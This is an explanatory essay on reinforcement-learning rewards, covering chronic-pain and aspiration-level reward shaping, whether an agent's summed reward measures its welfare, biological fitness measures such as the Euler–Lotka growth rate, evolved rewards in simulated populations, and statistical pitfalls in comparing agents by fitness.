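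The effect is easier to see in the group that used only objective reward and pain. No step there can be noxious, because r is never negative in these worlds, so both models deduct an almost constant amount. The best agent without pain collected 1,586.5, an agent with a deduction of about 0.05 per step collected 3,101.8, and a chronic-pain agent with a deduction of 0.7 collected 4,142.5. The chronic-pain agent got a reward of 0 at the food and −0.7 everywhere else, so its own return was about −600. The agents' learning and exploration rates also differed, so the deduction may not explain the whole improvement.

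In the same paper's group with objective reward and expectations, the worst performers across all the reward functions tried also had the chronic-pain model, so its advantage depends on careful tuning. That advantage disappeared when the food stayed in place, and the two best agents collected 2,295.0 and 2,295.6. When the food moved, an agent with an aspiration level and no pain collected 4,171.1, so a pain signal may add little to what an aspiration level already provides.

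### Success by the agent's own standard

An agent can choose as well as possible and still get a negative return by its own reward, so a negative return doesn't show that it chose badly by that standard. Dubey and colleagues also ran the task with ten options whose average payoffs didn't change over time. The best option paid 1 point on average, but the most successful fixed aspiration level was 3.5. An agent with that aspiration level would have an expected return of 5,000 × (1 − 3.5) = −12,500 even if it chose the best option on all 5,000 steps.

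The agent with this aspiration level had an own return of −12,851, compared with about −17,225 for a random policy. Its relative return, which is where its own return falls between that of the random policy and the best possible one, was 0.93. The agent rewarded only for the payoff had an own return of 4,384 and a relative return of 0.87. The agent with the aspiration level therefore did better by its own reward than the payoff agent did by its own, despite having a large negative return.

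The chronic-pain agent with a return of −600 did fairly well too. Its reward function never gives more than 0, and an agent that never found the food would have had a return of −3,500.

A reward that includes r − Q complicates this reading because it depends on the agent's own estimates. Two agents could take the same actions and find the same food, yet the one that expected less would have the higher return. An agent's own return then partly measures how far it exceeded its predictions.

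### Does own return measure how well the agent's life goes?

Neither team defends the bolder claim that an agent's own return measures its welfare, or how well its life goes for the agent itself. Dubey and colleagues assume that reward is happiness to explore the consequences, and they acknowledge that this blurs the difference between liking something and wanting it. Petrowski and Gašić say their models do not represent actual clinical pain.

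The claim also depends on these agents having welfare. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that present-day agents deserve a very small but nonzero degree of ethical consideration. Someone who accepts this can still doubt that the sum of an agent's rewards measures its welfare.

The main objection concerns the zero point of the reward scale. Tomasik imagines an agent with a fixed lifetime whose rewards are all zero or negative. If the designer adds a large enough constant to every reward, the total becomes positive, but the best sequence of actions stays the same. It would be strange if this turned a life of suffering into a happy one. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who points out that a robot with shifted rewards would still be "yelling for help" when injured.

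Adding 0.7 to each of the chronic-pain agent's rewards, for example, would raise its return from −600 to 2,900 but leave its food unchanged at 4,142.5 units. Daswani and Leike (2015) use the same argument in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* to conclude that reward cannot be happiness.

Despite the objection, if reward does track welfare, an agent's own return could still show which of two equally long lives would be better for it, though not whether either life was good. When the length of life is fixed, an extra step at the food adds 0.7 to this agent's total, whatever constant the designer has added to the reward.

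It also could not show which of two agents had the better life, because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary too, as Tomasik notes in an earlier version of the essay on the website Reducing Suffering.

### When a constant changes learning

One reply is that adding a constant to every reward may leave the best behaviour unchanged but still affect what an agent learns. Naik, Wan and colleagues tested this in *Reward Centering* (2024) with an agent that accepts or rejects jobs arriving at a group of servers. They made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The task never ends, so the constant does not change which policies are better, but standard Q-learning behaved very differently in the five versions. Agents that used reward centering learned in much the same way in all five.

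The constant matters because of the agent's starting estimates. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that adding a positive constant is equivalent to lowering those estimates. Untried actions then look bad, so the agent keeps to those it has tried. A negative constant encourages exploration, which is how aspiration levels and chronic pain helped the agents find food.

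The reply supports own return as a measure of welfare, though, only if the constant still matters when the agent's behaviour stays the same. A designer can keep the behaviour the same by adding 0.7 to each of the chronic-pain agent's rewards and starting all its estimates at 70 instead of 0. With γ = 0.99, the next state's estimate then adds an extra 0.99 × 70 = 69.3 to each update, and the reward adds another 0.7. The total of 70 is exactly how much higher the old estimate is, so the correction is the same as before.

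Given the same random numbers, the two agents would make the same choice at every step, but their returns would be −600 and 2,900. A fixed deduction from rewards can be reduced to optimistic starting estimates, although Dubey and colleagues report that comparing rewards with an aspiration level cannot. Their claim may be true of aspirations that change, or of the starting estimates they tried. Someone who thinks the second agent has a better life would have to explain why, since the agents differ only by constants added to the second agent's rewards and estimates.

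### Could there be a natural zero point?

Another reply is that some zero points are not arbitrary. Tomasik considers one based on whether the agent would prefer an experience to no experience at all. An agent that can end its life has a reason to do so early if its rewards are negative, and to live as long as possible if they are positive. But an agent with a fixed lifetime has no such choice, and people would still feel a difference between pain and pleasure if they knew exactly when they would die. Even an agent that has the choice cannot learn the value of death from experience, so its choice depends on its starting estimate. A defender of this zero point would need to show that the starting estimate is the correct value of not existing.

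The difference between seeking and avoiding might also set a zero point. If an agent got a positive reward for repairing its injuries, it would injure itself to repair them, so injury seems to call for a negative reward. In other cases the difference is unclear. For example, an agent that balances a pole could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. For this reply to succeed, we would need a test that uses how the agent works to distinguish seeking from avoiding, without relying on the sign of its reward.

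In animals, the neutral point may have a physical basis. Tomasik cites evidence that the brain has separate systems for approaching good things and avoiding bad ones, and suggests that it might lie between them. In *Key questions about artificial sentience*, Robert Long (2022) mentions that the balance of pleasure and pain may keep down the resources needed for the signals. Most artificial agents, by contrast, have a single reward number, and a computer needs the same resources to store 0.7 as −0.7.

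Petrowski and Gašić's agents come closer to having two systems, since they calculate pain separately. Their program also uses zero to separate harmless steps from noxious ones, so adding a constant to the rewards before the steps are labeled could change how much pain the normal-pain agent infers. But the researchers chose that threshold, and would need further reason to think it marks the point where things become bad for the agent.

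Daswani and Leike avoid the problem by defining happiness as the agent's prediction error:

r + γ × (estimated value after the step) − (estimated value before it)

If the designer adds c to every reward, both estimates rise by c/(1 − γ) once the agent has adjusted, and the changes cancel. The sign of this measure therefore shows whether things went better or worse than the agent expected, which the sign of the reward does not.

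Under Daswani and Leike's definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, whether it eats 60 meals or 10. This fits the observation that people get used to good and bad fortune, but it makes the measure a poor guide to how well a whole life goes. Daswani and Leike compared their definition with happiness ratings from a smartphone game with 18,420 players. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, against 0.59 for a model that added up rewards. They call this result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero and the two models made similar predictions.

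Multiplying an agent's rewards by ten also multiplies its prediction errors by ten, so we cannot compare the size of these errors between agents. Daswani and Leike suggest using one agent's estimates to evaluate both agents' histories, as a person might imagine being in someone else's position. This makes the numbers comparable for the same reason that a reference reward does, but the answer can depend on whose estimates we use, and each agent's estimates might rate the other agent as happier.

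## When the fitness measure itself misleads

Agent C ranks last by number of meals and first by number of opened boxes. Both measures are independent of the reward, so independence is not enough to decide which one to use. Even a sensible measure can give a misleading score if the evaluator also uses it to choose the winner.

### Two offspring early or three late

Biologists, who have used the idea of fitness for much longer, have no agreed mathematical definition that suits every population, according to *What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?* Some field studies use lifespan, and others use age at first breeding. *Different proxies, different stories?* compares several measures in bighorn sheep, including lambs born, lambs weaned and an individual growth rate, and finds that the measures are imperfectly correlated.

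Lifetime offspring and growth rate can rank two kinds of animal differently. Suppose both kinds always survive to breed, breed once without a mate, and then die. The early kind has two offspring at age 1, and the late kind has three at age 2. The late kind has more offspring per lifetime, but the early kind's population grows faster. If we start with one newborn of each, there are four of the early kind and three of the late kind after two years, and 1,024 of the early kind and 243 of the late kind after ten.

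The *Euler–Lotka equation* gives the growth rate. Suppose a population grows by a factor of eʳ every year and has B births this year. Then it had B × e⁻ʳˣ births x years ago. If a fraction l(x) of those animals survive to age x, and each survivor has m(x) offspring at that age, they account for B × e⁻ʳˣ × l(x) × m(x) of this year's births. Adding up the parents of all ages must give B, so dividing by B leaves

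sum over all ages x of e⁻ʳˣ × l(x) × m(x) = 1

*Physiological dynamics, reproduction‐maintenance allocations, and life history evolution* defines fitness as the r that solves this equation. With certain survival, l(x) is 1, and the two kinds of animal give

- early: 2e⁻ʳ = 1, so r = ln 2 = 0.69
- late: 3e⁻²ʳ = 1, so r = (ln 3)/2 = 0.55.

The equation contains a discount, because e⁻ʳˣ equals γˣ with γ = e⁻ʳ. In a population that doubles every year, γ is 0.5, so two offspring at age 1 are worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, and three at age 2 are worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. *The stagnation paradox* explains that offspring born earlier can contribute more to future generations. The risk that a parent dies before it can breed is another reason for the discount, but it doesn't apply here because survival is certain.

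The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent chooses its discount factor, but in a biological population the discount on future offspring depends on how fast the whole population is growing. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* warns that when several strategies coexist, this growth rate is not the same as the r that solves the Euler–Lotka equation for one strategy.

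The better strategy can therefore change with conditions. If only half of all newborns survive, the early kind leaves one surviving offspring and has a growth rate of 0, while the late kind leaves 1.5 and has a growth rate of 0.20. The late kind then does better by both measures. The early kind grows faster only if more than three quarters of newborns survive. In a population of constant size, r is 0, so there is no discount and lifetime offspring is a good guide.

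Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, instead base fitness on invasion, that is, on what happens when a few individuals of a new type appear in an established population. *Evolutionary fitness in ecology* notes that many studies recommend this kind of test because each of the usual measures rests on its own assumptions and suits only some circumstances.

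### Three rewards for one idea

Researchers who build simulated populations face the same choice. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, start from one general idea, that fitness is the stability of genetic information over time. They give each agent a *genotype*, a list of numbers that stand for genes, and measure how similar two agents are by the share of positions at which their lists match. They then propose three rewards:

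- The longevity reward gives the agent, on each step, the similarity of every distinct genotype that is still alive. Its own genotype counts as 1, however many copies exist.
- The replication reward adds the similarity of each newborn and subtracts that of each agent that dies.
- The combined reward adds up the similarity of all living agents, so ten copies of the agent's genotype count as 10.

The replication reward equals the change in the combined reward from one step to the next, so its undiscounted sum depends only on the number of copies at the start and end.

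Suppose three families share no genes with each other, and each starts with one agent, its founder. An evaluator adds up each reward for 100 steps, and keeps counting even if the founder dies.

| Family | Longevity | Replication | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent throughout | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One agent for 90 steps, then ten | 100 | 9 | 190 |
| Twenty agents for 50 steps, then none | 50 | −1 | 1,000 |

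The family that dies out ranks last on two of the measures and first on the third. It is not yet clear how differently agents would behave under the three rewards, which Rosseau and colleagues plan to test in a survival game.

In an earlier paper, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek used a reward much like the combined one to train agents that gather food, fight and reproduce in a grid world. Late in training, old agents that could no longer breed began to let younger relatives kill them and take their food. The population grew but the average lifespan fell, so an evaluator who measured lifespan would have concluded that the agents were getting worse.

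The paper also suggests a reward based on growth rate, which is the logarithm of the number of gene copies now divided by the number one step earlier. This matters when growth is risky. Suppose that in every generation a family either triples or dies out, with equal probability. Its expected size grows by 50% each generation, to about 58 times the original after ten generations, but its chance of surviving that long is 1 in 1,024. A family that reliably grows by 20% per generation is only about six times its original size after ten generations, yet it ranks higher on expected logarithmic growth.

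### When survival does the selecting

In a world where agents are born, breed and die, the experimenter doesn't have to write a fitness function, because agents that reproduce more pass on their reward functions more often. Abrantes and colleagues write that in such worlds, as in nature, the fitness function "is not defined anywhere". In *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, Bailey (2024) also lets survival define success, and doubts that anyone could find a single correct measure for something like an ecosystem.

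Kanagawa and Doya (2024) used this approach in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*. Their agents move around a flat world looking for food. Eating adds energy, while moving and merely staying alive use it up. An agent with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, but has to learn how to behave from scratch. The reward has two parts:

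w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

Both weights started near zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was positive in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya expected the weight on movement to become negative, since moving costs energy. It became slightly negative in three runs, but strongly positive in the other two.

They were surprised, because a reward for moving can make agents too active and inefficient at finding food. They guess that the reward helps newborns by giving them a reason to move before they find their first meal, but gets in the way once an agent has learned to forage. They did not test this, but one could release agents with and without the movement reward into the same world and see which kind takes over.

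A reward can also persist because it does too little harm for selection to remove it. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents ate about four and a half times as much per step, and the weight on movement showed no clear trend. When Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food, which takes energy away, the reward for eating it became positive in most runs. The agents still survived because their reward for normal food was larger. An evolved reward therefore doesn't necessarily improve fitness.

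Experimenters also influence the result through the rules for birth, death and energy use, even if they never define a score. Kanagawa and Doya chose how much energy movement uses so that the population would last. When movement used 50% more energy, five of ten test runs ended in extinction within about a million steps, and when it used twice as much, all of them did.

In a follow-up, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators that also evolve. With the standard settings, the prey's reward for movement was positive in all five runs, while the predators' was positive in some and negative in others. Predators with large mouths, which catch prey more easily, sometimes evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this may keep the prey population from collapsing. In one run, predators with a high reward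 for eating died out after the prey population suddenly fell. Those predators might have scored highly on prey eaten shortly before they died out.

The researchers also replaced the predators with pits that drained 10 units of energy from an agent, about a third of what prey need to breed. They wanted to see whether agents would evolve a fear of the pits, but the reward for seeing one became positive in every reported run, probably because food collected around the pits. Many agents died there, but those that stayed away would have found less to eat.

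Extinctions also complicate the use of population size as a measure of fitness. With the most plentiful food, so many populations died out that Kanagawa and Doya used only 5 of 13 runs. Those five averaged 25.4 predators, compared with 23.1 under the standard food supply, so predators appear to do better with more food. If we count each of the eight omitted runs as zero, the average drops to 9.8. A fair average would lie between these two figures, because predators were alive for part of the omitted runs. The omission matters less for the study itself, which was about the rewards that evolve in populations that last.

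### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an evaluator measures fitness by meals eaten and wants to find the best of 100 reward functions. Unknown to the evaluator, agents trained with any of them eat an average of 50 meals per lifetime. Luck makes individual lifetimes vary, with a standard deviation of 10 meals.

If the evaluator runs one lifetime with each reward function and the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 75. If the evaluator runs the winning reward function again, the agent will eat about 50 meals on average. The meals were counted correctly, but the evaluator picked the luckiest lifetime and treated its score as typical.

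Averaging over more lifetimes reduces the problem. With 25 lifetimes per reward function, the standard deviation of each average is 2 meals and the winner scores about 55. With 200 lifetimes each, even a search over 54,000 functions, as in the box world, would inflate the winner's score by only about 3 meals. In a real search some candidates are better than others, so the winner is usually good as well as lucky, but its score still tends to be too high. This inflation occurs even when no agent exploits the measure, so it is separate from the Goodhart effects of training on a proxy.

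A fitness measure can also build in this kind of selection. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) searches for new learning algorithms instead of new reward functions, using a language model to rewrite the code that turns experience into policy changes. The system trains each candidate algorithm with five seeds in each of five environments and tests the policy every 5,000 steps. It keeps only the highest test return from each run, averages these maximums over the seeds, and rescales the results to average them across environments.

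A run of a million steps has 200 tests. If a policy has a true average return of 50 and never improves, but its test results vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of the 200 will be about 77. Using more seeds does not correct this, because every run's maximum is inflated in the same way. If an algorithm's test results are noisier, its maximum is inflated more, so the measure can favour it over a steadier algorithm that is just as good.

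The maximum also ignores what happens after the peak. A run that reaches 200 once and then falls to 20 scores higher than a run that stays at 190. The two best algorithms reached high returns in most environments but often did not hold them until the end of training. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores such instability. Ignoring it is reasonable for someone who can save the best version of the policy and use it, but not for someone whose agent has to keep learning after it is deployed.

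The final results come from running the best saved policy from each seed for another 100 episodes, which removes most of the luck from the estimate of each saved policy's performance. But the algorithms' internal settings were also tuned after the search, and the results report the best performance found. To learn how well an algorithm usually does, an evaluator would need to fix the settings and train it again with new seeds.

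### Tuning an agent to its test

Fitness can still mislead when the evaluator uses new seeds but always the same environment. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues describe *environment overfitting*, in which a designer tailors a learning algorithm so closely to the test environment that it does badly in others it was meant for. In the extreme case, the designer could build the best policy for the test environment into the agent from the start, and that agent would beat every agent that has to learn, however many seeds the evaluator used.

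If a designer only wants an agent to work in one building, tailoring the agent to that building is useful. Whiteson and colleagues call such tailoring overfitting only when it improves the agent's test performance at the expense of its performance in the environments the designer cares about. The evaluator therefore has to say which environments those are.

Whiteson and colleagues' remedy is to draw environments at random from a defined range, let designers tune their agents on some of them, and test the agents on others. They tried this with three kinds of agent in randomly altered versions of three standard tasks. The first kind had to discover the range of its sensor readings as it ran, the second used a single fixed range wide enough for every version, and the third was given the correct range for each version. They tried 3,024 settings for each kind on 25 environments, then tested the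 best setting on 100 new ones.

The agents that discovered the range did much better than those with the fixed range, and about as well as those given the correct range. With a single test environment, the designer could have looked up the range, so the ability to discover it would have shown no benefit.

Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the evolved algorithms in five environments that the search had not used, which allows a rough check for the same problem. In the original five, CG-FPD, one of the two winners, beat all the standard algorithms in one environment, tied for first in another, and fell short of the best standard algorithm in three. In the five new ones, it again had one win, one tie and three losses. The count is crude, but it shows no sign that the search had overfitted to its environments.

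When agents are tested in many environments, their ranking can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose Agent X eats 10, 10 and 100 meals in three worlds, and Agent Y eats 12, 12 and 60. X has the higher average, 40 against 28, but Y wins in two of the three worlds. The average makes sense if a meal is worth the same everywhere. If the scores are returns from unrelated tasks, changing the units of one task could reverse the order of the averages, so counting wins is safer.

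When Whiteson and colleagues pooled their three tasks, the two methods gave different results. Among the agents that had to discover the range, the one with the highest average score did significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than the one that had won the most such comparisons during tuning.

### How to make a fitness comparison more reliable

An evaluator comparing two reward functions can guard against much of this by fixing the fitness measure and the range of environments in advance. The evaluator can then use one group of environments for searching and tuning, and the rest, with new training seeds, for the final score. If the number of meals per lifetime has a standard deviation of 10, the average over 100 test lifetimes is typically within about 1 meal of the true value.

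Testing both reward functions in the same environments helps make the comparison fair, because neither gets easier ones. If the two were equally good, a given one would win at least 60 environments out of 100 only about 3% of the time. But the test environments provide a fair test only once. An evaluator who improves a reward function after seeing the results needs new environments to test it again, because the old ones have become part of the tuning.

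Bolouri and colleagues took a similar precaution with their ten card tasks. They drew the 15 policies for each method at random from the final survivors, without looking at how well any of them did on the tasks.

Both reward functions should also get the same amount of tuning. In the example with equally good reward functions, the best of 4 single-lifetime scores is about 60 and the best of 100 is about 75, so a researcher who tries more versions of a favourite will seem to have found something better. Testing in new environments removes this false impression, but not the real advantage of trying more versions when some are better than others. Equal tuning can also mean different things. Bolouri and colleagues gave every policy the same amount of training, but the number of policies varied between methods, so total training could vary too. Someone with a fixed computing budget would want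 the totals to match.

None of this helps if the measure counts the wrong thing, so the evaluator also needs at least one other measure that could plausibly disagree with the first. *Manipulation of feeding regime alters sexual dimorphism for lifespan*, a study of fruit flies, reports both lifetime offspring and the growth rate r, which gives more weight to early reproduction. Abrantes and colleagues compared their training method with an evolutionary algorithm by population size, and then put families trained by each method into the same world. The families from the evolutionary algorithm had smaller populations when they lived alone, and the families trained by the other method quickly drove them to extinction in the shared world, so the two measures agreed. If two measures disagree, the evaluator should report both, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

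The evaluator should also watch what the agents do. The families from the evolutionary algorithm moved diagonally across the world in a line, so that they reached each square after its food had fully grown back. This works well for a family with no rivals, but the population count did not show that it depended on their absence. In the world with pits, the location of the food explains why a positive reward for seeing a pit is useful. Watching is slow, and an observer can miss a problem or invent a reason for harmless behaviour, so it is best used to suggest a new measurement. For example, the evaluator could scatter the food evenly and see whether the reward for approaching pits still evolves.
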